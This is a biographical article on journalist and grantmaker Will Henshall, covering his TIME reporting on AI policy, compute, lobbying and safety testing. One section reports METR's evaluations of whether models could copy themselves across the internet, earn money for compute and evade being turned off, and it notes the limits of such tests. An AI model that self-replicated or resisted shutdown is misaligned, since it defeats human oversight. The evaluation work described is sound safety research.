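# Will Henshall: career in technology policy, AI reporting at TIME and AI grantmaking

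## Education, policy work and present job

Will Henshall is a senior program officer at Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. From about June 2023 to mid-2024 he reported on technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI), for the magazine TIME. Before that he studied chemistry at Oxford, worked in management consulting and took a master's degree in public policy at Harvard.

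Henshall no longer works at TIME, though a web search can suggest otherwise because the magazine left his author page, *Will Henshall*, unchanged long after he had gone. A copy from November 2025 still lists him as an editorial fellow and describes his work in the present tense ("He covers tech, with a focus on AI"). By then he had been at Open Philanthropy for about sixteen months. Author pages exist mainly to collect a writer's articles, so a magazine has little reason to revise one after the writer leaves. The page is good evidence that Henshall held the post, but not of when he held it.

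The main sources for the rest of his career are three short biographies. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published one while he was a student at Harvard. Open Philanthropy's staff biography, *Will Henshall*, dates from his first year at the funder, and Coefficient Giving's *Will Henshall* is its successor.

| Biography | Date | Post given | Earlier jobs | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
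| Social Market Foundation | Undated, from his time at Harvard | Master in Public Policy candidate | Tony Blair Institute, Bain & Company | Oxford MChem |
| Open Philanthropy | Copy from March 2025 | Program associate, AI Governance and Policy | TIME, Bain & Company | Harvard master's, Oxford MChem |
| Coefficient Giving | Copy from November 2026 | Senior program officer, Short Timelines Special Projects | TIME, Bain & Company | Harvard master's, Oxford MChem |

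The two funder biographies differ little apart from the funder's name and Henshall's job title, and both contain the same slip ("a editorial fellow"). They are effectively one text, so their agreement adds no evidence. The Social Market Foundation's biography is older and worded separately, and it matches them on Bain and the Oxford degree. Organisations usually get such biographies from their subjects, so the match probably means that Henshall has described himself consistently, not that anyone checked the details. The three biographies don't contradict each other.

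### From chemistry to policy

The MChem is Oxford's four-year undergraduate chemistry degree, which ends with a year of research. None of the biographies gives his research topic or the year he finished. At Bain & Company, an international management consultancy, he was an associate consultant, the firm's entry grade for new graduates. His clients and projects there are not public.

He was also a policy fellow at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former British prime minister set up to advise governments and publish policy research. Only the Social Market Foundation's biography mentions the fellowship. It lists the institute before Bain, so if the list runs backwards in time, as such lists often do, he worked at Bain first. The funder's biography gives the impression that Henshall went from consulting to Harvard to journalism with no policy job in between, but it is only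 three sentences long, so the omission doesn't cast doubt on the fellowship. There may be other posts that all three biographies leave out.

The dates of his Harvard degree are also missing but easier to guess. The Master in Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, normally takes two years. Henshall co-wrote a report for the Social Market Foundation in March 2023 and was at TIME by about June, which would fit with him graduating that spring.

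As a student, he researched regulatory policy, the geopolitics of technological standards, and online harms from digital platforms, according to his Social Market Foundation biography. Technological standards are shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, for example in mobile networks. Governments compete over them because a country whose firms shape a standard can gain royalties and influence from it. "Online harms" is a British policy term for the damage people suffer through internet services, such as abuse or the exploitation of children. These subjects are close to AI policy, but the biography does not mention AI, and no evidence has surfaced that he worked on it before he joined TIME.

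### The report on regulation

Only the work on regulatory policy led to a publication that is easy to find. *Reducing the burden of government regulation* (Gibson, Henshall and Banda, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to cut red tape in Britain and elsewhere. The Social Market Foundation published the report on 9 March 2023, according to its *Latest Publications*.

Its lead author, Stephen Gibson, was a senior fellow at Harvard and chaired the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the British government's estimates of what new regulations will cost and achieve, so he was writing about a system he helped to run. The report starts from the familiar economic argument that complying with regulation costs businesses money, which they pass on to customers in higher prices. British firms with heavier costs than their foreign rivals become less competitive, both abroad and at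 home. Regulation can also discourage innovation and make it harder for new firms to enter a market.

Governments had been trying to deal with this for years. Britain's "one in, one out" rule, adopted in 2011, for example, required any department imposing a new cost on business to remove an old one of equal size. The report assesses how well such schemes worked and draws lessons for future ones. The first lesson, according to Gibson, is that politicians must clearly signal their support, because reducing the burden of regulation often conflicts with their other objectives. A minister who wants safer buildings or cleaner rivers will usually want more rules, and a general promise to cut red tape fails unless someone senior defends it.

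The report was also aimed at the Retained EU Law Bill, which Parliament was then debating. The bill dealt with European Union laws that Britain had kept after Brexit, and its original version would have let many of them lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to save them. Gibson (2023) warned that the bill risked missing a "golden opportunity" to improve business regulation. In May 2023, two months after the report, the government replaced the automatic deadline with a list of specific laws to repeal. The bill had many critics, so there is no reason to credit the report with that change.

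It is impossible to tell how much of this is Henshall's own thinking. His name comes second of three on the title page, before Tasila Banda's, but the think tank's summary and the Harvard Kennedy School's notice both describe the paper as Gibson's review. Its arguments can't safely be quoted as his views on regulation. The report does show that, a few months before he began writing about AI laws for TIME, he had worked with a senior British official on why governments find regulation hard to get right.

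### Writing before TIME

The Social Market Foundation adds that Henshall had written for publications including the Boston Globe and the Fabian Society, a British think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. It gives no titles or dates. Web searches have found neither piece, nor any Tony Blair Institute report under his name.

The credits are plausible. Students at the Harvard Kennedy School often publish in newspapers, and the school's *Student Published Work* lists many columns that came out of particular courses there. Several appeared in the Boston Globe. In April 2022 Randy Kotti wrote there about whether to take out a loan to intern for the United Nations, and that October Grace Park wrote a tribute to Ash Carter, the former US defence secretary. These are opinion columns and personal essays, which a writer can publish without having worked in a newsroom. Henshall's piece may have been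 similar, though that is a guess.

None of the biographies lists a reporting job before TIME. Henshall seems to have come to the magazine from policy research, having already published some commentary, and to have begun reporting there. But the biographies omit other details, so they may also omit an earlier reporting job.

### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Henshall joined Open Philanthropy in July 2024. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who chairs the organisation. It supports causes as varied as vaccine research, farm animal welfare and AI safety, and tries to compare them. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as equalising marginal returns, which means the last dollar spent on one cause should do about as much good as the last dollar spent on any other. To do this, staff often make rough calculations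 of what a grant is likely to achieve.

His earliest title on record there is program associate for AI Governance and Policy. It appears in the March 2025 copy of his biography, eight months after he started, so it may not be the role he joined in. AI governance here covers the laws, standards and company practices that might keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He had reported on much the same subjects for TIME, but a grantmaker helps decide which research and advocacy to fund.

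By January 2026 he had become senior program officer for Short Timelines Special Projects, and Coefficient Giving still listed that title in a copy of his biography from 14 November 2026. This looks like a fast promotion from "program associate", though the step could be smaller than it sounds, because the funder changed its name in the same period and may have changed its job titles too.

People who work on AI use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when some advanced form of AI will arrive, and someone with short timelines thinks it could arrive soon. In the team's name, the word refers to transformative AI, a term that Open Philanthropy helped to popularise. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, used the term in 2016 for AI that would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

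Claire Zabel leads Henshall's team as managing director. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team "researches, identifies, and implements new initiatives" that she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. The word "implements" suggests that the team starts projects itself as well as funding other people's. The team doesn't have to be certain that transformative AI is close, but it does have to think the chance is high enough to be worth preparing for.

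A funder has a practical reason to treat that possibility separately, because some of the most useful things it can fund take years to produce results. A scholarship for a doctoral student may take five years or more to produce an independent researcher, and if transformative AI arrives in three, most of the benefit comes too late. A project that can show results within months then becomes more attractive, even if a funder expecting to have decades would consider it second-rate. Coefficient Giving does not say how many years count as "soon", and its description of the team names no projects, so it is hard to judge how far this reasoning shapes the team's work.

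Zabel joined the team from elsewhere at the same funder, where she ran work on global catastrophic risks capacity building from 2018 to 2024 and, for some of that time, also oversaw the biosecurity and pandemic preparedness programme. Earlier she was a research analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Max Daniel holds the same title as Henshall. According to Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel*, he has a master's in mathematics and worked in research and project management at organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. These organisations included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Unlike either of them, Henshall came through consulting and a newsroom.

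Henshall's reasons for taking the job are not on record, and no public statement by him about leaving journalism has come to light. His job title does not show what he believes about AI either. Someone could join a short-timelines team because they are convinced that transformative AI is a few years away, or because they think that is unlikely but want someone to be prepared.

His own work at the funder is just as poorly documented. Apart from the staff biographies, no grant write-up, paper or talk that names him in either post has turned up. This is not surprising, since grantmakers do much of their work in internal memos and private conversations with applicants, but it means outsiders cannot tell which grants or projects he has shaped.

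## His time at TIME and the range of his articles

Henshall's year at TIME is much better documented publicly than his grantmaking, because the magazine dates its articles and lists them by author. The earliest article on his author page is "Schumer Wants AI to Be Explainable. It's Harder Than It Sounds", dated 23 June 2023.

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, had presented a framework for AI legislation two days earlier. One of its aims was for companies to be able to explain why an AI system gave a particular answer. This is possible in principle with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the rules and someone can trace a result back through them. A system like ChatGPT runs on billions of numbers set during training, and its engineers can look up any of them and still not know why it invented a court case. In its summary of the article, the magazine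 wrote that policymakers would have to regulate "a technology even experts struggle to fully understand". It was a natural first subject for Henshall, who had just spent two years studying public policy.

TIME may not have hired Henshall specifically to cover AI. As a new technology reporter in July and early August, he seems to have taken whatever stories came up, and many that summer were about AI. On 3 July he compared weather apps, and on 25 July, after Twitter became X, he recommended alternatives to it. Between those articles he wrote about Bill Gates's views on AI risk, Elon Musk's new company xAI, and Claude 2, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. In early August he reported experts' doubts about a material that supposedly conducted electricity without resistance at everyday temperatures.

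The author page then lists 23 articles from 25 August to 15 December 2023, all about AI. It lists none between 25 August and 19 September, but Henshall was also working on TIME's first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. In *TIME100 AI 2023*, Henshall (2023) profiled Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Whittlestone argued that governments were not taking extreme risks from AI seriously enough and that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. He may have written other entries for the list.

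Sam Jacobs, the magazine's editor-in-chief, introduced the list on 7 September in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023). He wrote that TIME's journalists had tried to convey how fast AI was growing, and he pointed readers to a recent story by Henshall with charts of that growth. Henshall's first article had appeared less than three months earlier. No announcement of Henshall's assignment to the AI beat has turned up, but a reasonable guess is that it became his main job in late August or early September 2023.

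### Counting the articles

Three pages of TIME's author listing, saved at different times, give the headlines, summaries and dates of 51 articles. Roughly four in five are about AI.

| Period | Articles | On AI | Other subjects | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 21 September 2023 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 21 September to 15 December 2023 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 February to 2 May 2024 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
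| Total | 51 | 41 | 9 | 1 |

An article counts as being about AI if its headline or summary presents AI as a main part of the story. Most cases are obvious. The borderline one is a short profile of David Baker, a biochemist who designs new proteins. His laboratory relies heavily on AI, but the summary mentions only proteins. A stricter reader might also exclude an October 2023 article on the decline of internet freedom, because AI is only part of the explanation in its summary. Neither choice changes the overall result much. The count does, however, give a guide to eclipse apps the same weight as a long investigation.

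News events probably help explain why the autumn 2023 articles were all about AI. In under two months, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and then took him back. By the following spring, Henshall was writing about other subjects again. TIME described his job as covering technology "with a focus on AI", which fits both periods.

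The listing is missing the weeks between mid-December 2023 and early February 2024, and everything after 2 May 2024. The author page for autumn 2023 shows that the full listing ran to four pages. The last page has 11 articles, and if the other three had 20 each, the total was about 71, which leaves 20 outside the count. Ten later articles are known from other sources, so about ten remain for the winter, assuming TIME's four-page listing already included his last pieces. That is slightly below his usual pace for seven weeks, as one would expect over Christmas.

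At least two of the winter articles were about AI. *What to Expect from AI in 2024* (Henshall, 2024) appeared on 11 January, and *When AI Might Outsmart Humans* (Henshall, 2024) eight days later. The print magazine also ran a forecast that month, *Get ready for the year ahead in AI* (Henshall, 2024), which was probably a version of the first article. It opens with an example of how hard such forecasts are. Just before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI told its head of sales to expect a "low-key research preview" that would not affect sales. Henshall wrote that more than 180 million people had since used ChatGPT.

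Eight of the ten articles after 2 May are mainly about AI, which brings the total to 49 out of 61, still about four in five.

Henshall also wrote a large share of TIME's AI coverage. In his first year as a fellow, he wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 16 articles listed on TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* section page from 20 March to 6 June 2024. Billy Perrigo, an established TIME correspondent who also covered AI, wrote three, including one with Henshall. The page is incomplete (it omits at least one guest essay from that May), and Perrigo may have been busy with longer projects.

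### The range of subjects

Government was his largest subject, and by a rough count 18 of the 41 AI articles are about laws, regulators, public spending or diplomacy. In the United States he followed the slow progress of legislation. He wrote about Schumer again in late October 2023, when the senator held his second AI forum, and on 21 February 2024 he spoke to members of a new House task force about what Republicans and Democrats could agree on. Two weeks earlier he had reported that Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, had been chosen to run the new US AI Safety Institute.

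He also covered AI policy outside the United States. In September 2023 he wrote about China's new AI rules and how they might influence American lawmakers, a cautious report from Britain's competition regulator, and the United Nations' hopes for an agency to help countries manage AI together. That November he covered France, Germany and Italy's attempt to limit European regulation of the most powerful models. In February 2024 he asked whether Europe was too late to build its own AI industry. Several other articles dealt with competition between states. In October 2023 he explained the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and with Anna Gordon he wrote about China's part in the British summit. In March 2024 he reported a surge in US military spending on AI.

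When covering companies, Henshall mostly wrote quick explanations of the day's news. He reported the departure of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day it happened, 17 November 2023. Three days later, he introduced readers to Emmett Shear, the company's third chief executive in three days. He also covered Amazon's $4 billion deal with Anthropic, the launch of Google DeepMind's Gemini models and OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

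Henshall wrote fewer science stories, but he returned to one of them. In October 2023 he described a race to read Roman scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius had buried almost 2,000 years earlier. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so contestants trained AI to find traces of ink in scans of them, and a college student had decoded part of one. In February 2024 he reported that researchers could read enough to follow the argument. The ancient author seemed to be asking whether things give more pleasure because they are scarce. In November 2023 he also wrote about an AI system that had increased the number of known stable materials tenfold, which could help in making batteries and chips.

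Henshall also wrote about AI in everyday life. In November 2023, he reported that experts doubted new measures by Meta and Microsoft would do much against AI fakes in elections. He and Simmone Shah wrote about people using AI to find matches and write messages on dating apps. In April 2024, he explained data annotation, the human work of labelling and checking AI training material, to readers who might want to earn money from it.

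His articles on other subjects vary widely. Before the solar eclipse of April 2024, he wrote one guide to photographing it with a phone and another to the best apps for following it. For an article on tipping, five people recorded their habits for a week. He also covered a Supreme Court case on whether Florida and Texas could restrict how social media companies moderate posts, and a website where users bet on each other's love lives. On 21 March 2024 he published two articles, one on the poor state of AI safety testing and one presenting a psychologist's case that the fear of smartphones is a moral panic.

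### Longer interviews and the last article

In May and June 2024 Henshall moved towards longer interviews and profiles, several of them with people who ran companies or ministries. *Intel's CEO on Turning Skeptics Into Believers* (Henshall, 2024) is an interview with Pat Gelsinger, who was trying to revive the American chipmaker. Intel had received the most money of any company under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Henshall pointed out that Intel's shares had just fallen 31% in a month and asked what Gelsinger knew that investors didn't. He also suggested that Intel's patriotic image was "slightly opportunistic", since a listed company exists to serve its shareholders. Gelsinger replied that before the act an American factory cost 30 to 40% more than one elsewhere, so building at home would have made Intel uncompetitive. His answer is fair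 on costs, but it rather supports Henshall's point about opportunism.

Henshall also wrote a reported profile of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, who was leaving office to promote *Plurality*, a book about how technology could strengthen democracy, written with the economist Glen Weyl and more than a hundred volunteers. Henshall followed Tang around universities in Boston and spent four hours with the pair at Weyl's house. He describes Tang's effect on audiences warmly but is more critical of the plan. Weyl wanted a billion sympathisers by 2030 and wondered if that was too modest, while Henshall wrote that "many might think" the targets "delusional". He also quotes the political scientist Sara Newland, who questioned whether Taiwan's digital projects had made it well governed or whether it had such projects because it was well governed already. The surviving copy of the article has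 no date, but an unofficial copy of his author page places it between an article of 13 May and the Gelsinger interview of 30 May.

His profile of Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, is harder to find because it has had at least three titles. The print version, in the 24 June issue, is titled *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (Henshall, 2024). The profile appeared online on 6 June. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose director Henshall quoted, listed it as *How Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Became America's Point Woman on AI* (CSET, 2024), and TIME's section page has a shorter title. Henshall interviewed Raimondo in her office on 21 May. He opens by recalling that AI was a niche subject in Washington until mid-2023, when he began writing about it.

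Henshall's last TIME article was probably an interview with Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, although the Raimondo profile is the last with a firm date. Henshall and Mensch spoke in May, but the introduction mentions money that Mistral announced "in June" (on June 11). That wording suggests that June was already over, so the interview may have come out after Henshall had left for Open Philanthropy in July. The unofficial copy of his author page also puts the interview at the top. TIME's AI section for the rest of 2024 lists nothing by him after the Raimondo profile, but it doesn't list the Mensch interview either.

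Mensch wanted Mistral to release its models openly, so that anyone could download and alter them. Henshall asked whether he could imagine building a model with abilities that would stop him from releasing it. "Not in the foreseeable future," Mensch told TIME. He compared AI to the programming language C, which nobody has banned even though people can write malicious software in it. Henshall also asked whether a company that relied on Microsoft for computing power could be Europe's independent champion. Mensch answered that Mistral used four cloud providers. Those he named are all American, though Henshall did not point this out.

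### Why AI, and who paid

Henshall has not publicly explained why he took up AI. His biographies don't give a reason, and no interview or personal essay on the subject has surfaced. His policy training may have drawn him to it, or TIME may have needed someone to cover it, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

Who paid for his fellowship is also unknown. This matters because some foundations pay for journalists to work in newsrooms on subjects the foundations care about, and readers may want to know when that happens. TIME has used such arrangements. In May 2023, a month before Henshall's first article, TIME (2023) announced that the Outrider Foundation would support its correspondent W.J. Hennigan's reporting on nuclear security. The Tarbell Fellowship supports a later editorial fellow, Tharin Pillay, according to TIME's *Tharin Pillay*. That programme pays for journalists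 covering AI to spend nine months in a newsroom, and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* lists TIME among the previous year's hosts.

There is no evidence that Henshall had the same funder as Pillay, although they had the same title and covered the same field. His author page names no outside supporter, and neither do the Tang and Mensch articles, which end with only his email address. TIME named the funder in the other two cases, so the omission is weak evidence against an outside grant. It is not conclusive, because his author page describes him in two short sentences and TIME could have disclosed a funder elsewhere.

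## What his main AI articles reported

Many of Henshall's AI articles were quick news reports, but five examined in more depth how fast the technology was improving, what it cost and whether governments could control it. They describe the situation in 2023 and 2024, and parts of them are now out of date.

### Why AI kept improving

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) is about why most people working in AI expected its rapid progress to continue. Henshall wrote that AI improves when three inputs (compute, data and algorithms) grow, and that all three had been growing for years. His main source was Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch (now Epoch AI), which studies trends in AI.

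Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. In training, a system makes a prediction about an example, measures its error and adjusts its internal numbers, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the work in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957 needed about 700,000 operations to learn whether a card had a mark on its left or right side. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros), about 30 billion billion times as many.

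For decades this growth came mainly from cheaper chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, so the same money bought more compute. Most researchers thought much bigger models would bring diminishing returns. Sevilla told Henshall that people realised around 2010 that this was wrong, and developers began to spend far more. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 had cost over $100 million.

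More data gives a system more examples to learn from. A language model trained on more baseball reports, for instance, can better learn that "run" often follows "home". Henshall wrote that the Perceptron learned from six data points and LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, from around one billion. The LLaMA figure looks much too low, though a higher one would only have strengthened his case. Meta said it trained the largest versions on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and Henshall did not explain what counts as a data point.

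Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute or data. Epoch estimated that these improvements had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Training compute was doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year, according to an Epoch figure that Henshall quoted that November. Multiplying the two annual rates suggests that the leading developers had the equivalent of about ten times as much compute each year as the year before.

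The most obvious obstacle was a shortage of data. Epoch's researchers had predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. But Henshall quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought there was plenty left, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who saw "maybe a 10% chance" that a shortage would interrupt progress. Both worked for companies that needed investors to believe in further progress. Sevilla, who had less at stake, was also confident because he expected developers to find ways around the problem, such as using lower-quality text.

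So far the optimists about AI progress have been right. A later TIME article quoted another Epoch researcher, Ege Erdil, who said good data was especially scarce in mathematics and reasoning but did not expect AI progress to slow overall. Epoch AI has since compared four measures of AI ability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These improved two to three times as fast as other models. Henshall's headline has held up well, though like most writers at the time he did not predict the role of reasoning models. His article covered the compute used in training, but reasoning models also use a great deal when they answer.

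### What it cost

Henshall wrote about the cost of AI again in June 2024, in TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*. The article covers *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study by two researchers from Stanford and three from Epoch AI. The researchers found that the cost of the compute needed to train the most capable models was doubling every nine months. TIME summarized this more loosely as the cost of "building artificial intelligence", but the figure excludes staff costs.

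To estimate each model's compute cost, the researchers counted only the share of the chips' price that matched the share of their working life spent on training. Costs that double every nine months grow about 2.5 times a year and 16 times in three years. At that rate, if a model cost $100 million to train, roughly Altman's figure for GPT-4, its equivalent three years later would cost $1.6 billion. Ben Cottier, who led the study, expected billion-dollar training runs by 2027 or sooner.

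Amodei forecast a steeper rise. He told TIME that the models due later in 2024 would cost around $1 billion to develop, and the article added that the next generation would cost about $10 billion if the trend continued. Cottier thought cost growth might exceed its historical rate for a couple of years and then return to it.

The researchers also estimated that staff costs made up 29% to 49% of the total for four models, including GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. This estimate is rougher because they multiplied the number of authors on the paper announcing each model by average pay and the likely length of the project, and some of those people may have worked on it only briefly.

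Epoch AI has since revised the main estimate slightly upwards. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) puts the growth rate at about 2.8 times a year for the largest models. Epoch AI's newest figures, from June and September 2026, track the largest single data centres instead of individual models.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in three years at that rate | Source |
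|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training compute, as Henshall reported it | 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times | TIME |
| Cost of training compute, later estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | Cottier and Rahman |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times | 12 times | Epoch AI |

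Even a one-month difference in doubling time adds up quickly. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, which implies that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each unit of electricity every year. The data-centre figures don't measure what a 2026 model cost, because a company can use one site to train several models and serve its customers.

Henshall ended the article by writing that if costs kept rising at the same rate, only the technology giants, the companies they backed and a few other rich organisations could compete. The researchers warned about so few organisations controlling such a powerful technology.

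### Biden's executive order

Governments had already begun to use compute to decide which models to regulate. On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Henshall examined what it would do in practice in his TIME article *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. The order required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department came up with a better definition, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 100 million billion billion operations.

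No model had yet reached that level. GPT-4's training had used about a fifth of that much compute, and with training compute doubling every six months, a model a little over a year newer would reach the threshold. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said officials had chosen the number for that reason, but he also called compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said companies might design models to stay just below the threshold.

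The 63-page order did not explain what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous, and Henshall's sources disagreed. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the matter "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, believed the government would block the model or even order its deletion. He cited the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over industry for national security. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought using the act even to demand information was "very aggressive" and that using it against an unsafe model would be "a stretch". Blanchard's opinion probably deserves more weight on a question of law. The White House did not respond in time for publication.

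Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so nobody had to settle the argument. Kaushik had told Henshall that the order stood a better chance than most because it had support from the president down, but that support ended when Biden left office. Toner had said it was now up to Congress to reinforce the order, but Congress had not written the reporting duty into law. California still used the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

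### Lobbying in Washington

In "Big Tech Dominates AI Lobbying in D.C.", published on 30 April 2024, Henshall measured technology companies' efforts to shape any AI law Congress might write. TIME also printed the article under the title *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024), and a forum user called Espiritdescali reposted the online text.

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. Of the 451, 334 were lobbying on AI for the first time. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, the card company Visa and the civil rights organisation NAACP. The count exaggerates the change somewhat, because OpenSecrets searched disclosure forms for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so an organisation that already lobbied could join the list just by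 mentioning the subject. Two congressional staffers told Henshall that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that far more of them wanted to talk about AI.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a nonprofit, spent $80,000. These totals cover every issue a company lobbied on, from tax to privacy, and nobody outside the companies knows how much went on AI. Axios (2025) gave a lower figure for Microsoft, $9 million, perhaps because it counted fewer subsidiaries. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, estimated that the big companies spent five to ten times as much as civil society. He had an interest in the comparison, but the published totals also show the companies spending far more.

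The article's most serious claim was that companies that publicly called for regulation privately asked for weak or voluntary rules. This claim rests largely on nonprofit advocates and anonymous congressional staffers, and Henshall quoted no reply from the companies. But he quoted Kaushik, who by then worked at an advisory firm and said that most companies were trying to strengthen national security or the economy, though they obviously cared about profits too.

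Spending has grown a great deal since. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and Anthropic $3.1 million. Henshall's headline was therefore still true, since Meta alone spent more than four times as much as the two combined. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

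The AI companies are now catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, still the most of any Big Tech firm.

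### Safety testing

The rules that companies and governments were discussing often relied on safety testing, which means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after its release. Biden's order, the European Union's AI Act and the declaration that 29 countries signed at Britain's AI summit all called for it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had built their own safety plans around it. In *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Henshall (2024) asked whether the tests were good enough for these uses, and everyone he spoke to who worked on them said they were not.

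He centred the article on Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit with 20 employees that had tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests. METR first looked for signs that a model could copy itself across the internet and earn money to pay for computers. It later broadened its tests to include whether a model could carry out complex tasks without supervision. Barnes was especially worried about a system that could act independently, because people might not be able to turn it off.

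To give each model the best chance of success, METR's researchers searched for the most effective instructions, supplied useful tools and trained the model further on the skills it would need. Even with this help, the models of early 2024 came nowhere near copying themselves. When a model fell that far short, METR could be fairly confident that it would be harmless in this respect after release, even if someone made it slightly more powerful.

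This method works only when models fail by a wide margin. If a model nearly succeeds, the researchers have to wonder whether a better instruction or tool would have let it succeed, and they can't try them all. Barnes expected METR to become less sure of its results as models improved. Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, said the field did not yet know how to evaluate models systematically. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, doubted that good enough tests would be ready within a year, while AI would keep improving.

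Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, objected to the whole approach, warning that METR could be helping with "safetywashing", in which companies use immature tests to justify building dangerous systems. Barnes agreed that it would be better to stop building larger models until people understood the risks. But she argued that nobody had imposed such a pause, and that a flawed testing plan that a company could improve was better than none.

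Leahy also questioned METR's independence, because Barnes had worked at OpenAI and companies could refuse access to an evaluator who criticised them. Barnes replied that METR made its staff sell any financial interests in the companies it tested, and that governments should require companies to give evaluators access. Painter conceded that METR's work was closer to a research collaboration than to outside oversight. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the enthusiasm for testing distracted from laws that would make companies liable for harm. Barnes largely accepted this too, so the dispute was mainly about whether inadequate tests did more good than harm.

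### Profiles, sources and opinions

Henshall also profiled two researchers whose work bears on these questions, Anton Korinek and Sevilla. The profile of Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, appeared on 16 April 2024. According to TIME's summary, Korinek, unlike most top economists, thinks policymakers should take AI's power to disrupt more seriously. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* refers readers to a TIME profile, presumably the one of Sevilla, for the organisation's origin story.

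Three of Henshall's articles drew on Epoch. It supplied most of the evidence on AI progress and the compute figures in the article on Biden's order, and three of the cost study's five authors were from Epoch. Henshall named Epoch each time, and few other organisations collected such data. But because the articles share a source, they do not independently confirm one another.

No signed opinion essay by Henshall on AI risk has been found, and TIME marks the articles on safety testing and Biden's order as not opinion in its page data. The warnings in them come from people he quoted. Amodei said that AI could help more people "wreak havoc", and Leahy said that nobody knew how to evaluate the models. Henshall's own views are clearest in small judgements, such as his description of the models of 2024 as "reassuringly bad" at copying themselves. In the 2023 article he also stated as fact that compute,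 data and algorithms drive progress predictably, which was close to Sevilla's position.

His choice of sources is harder to interpret. In the safety-testing article, the critics he quoted at length thought METR's work did too little about serious dangers. He gave one sentence to the leaders of Meta and the AI company Cohere, who thought such dangers far-fetched. This imbalance could reflect his own view of the risks. But it also suits an article about whether the tests work, since people who doubt the danger have less to say about how to test for it.

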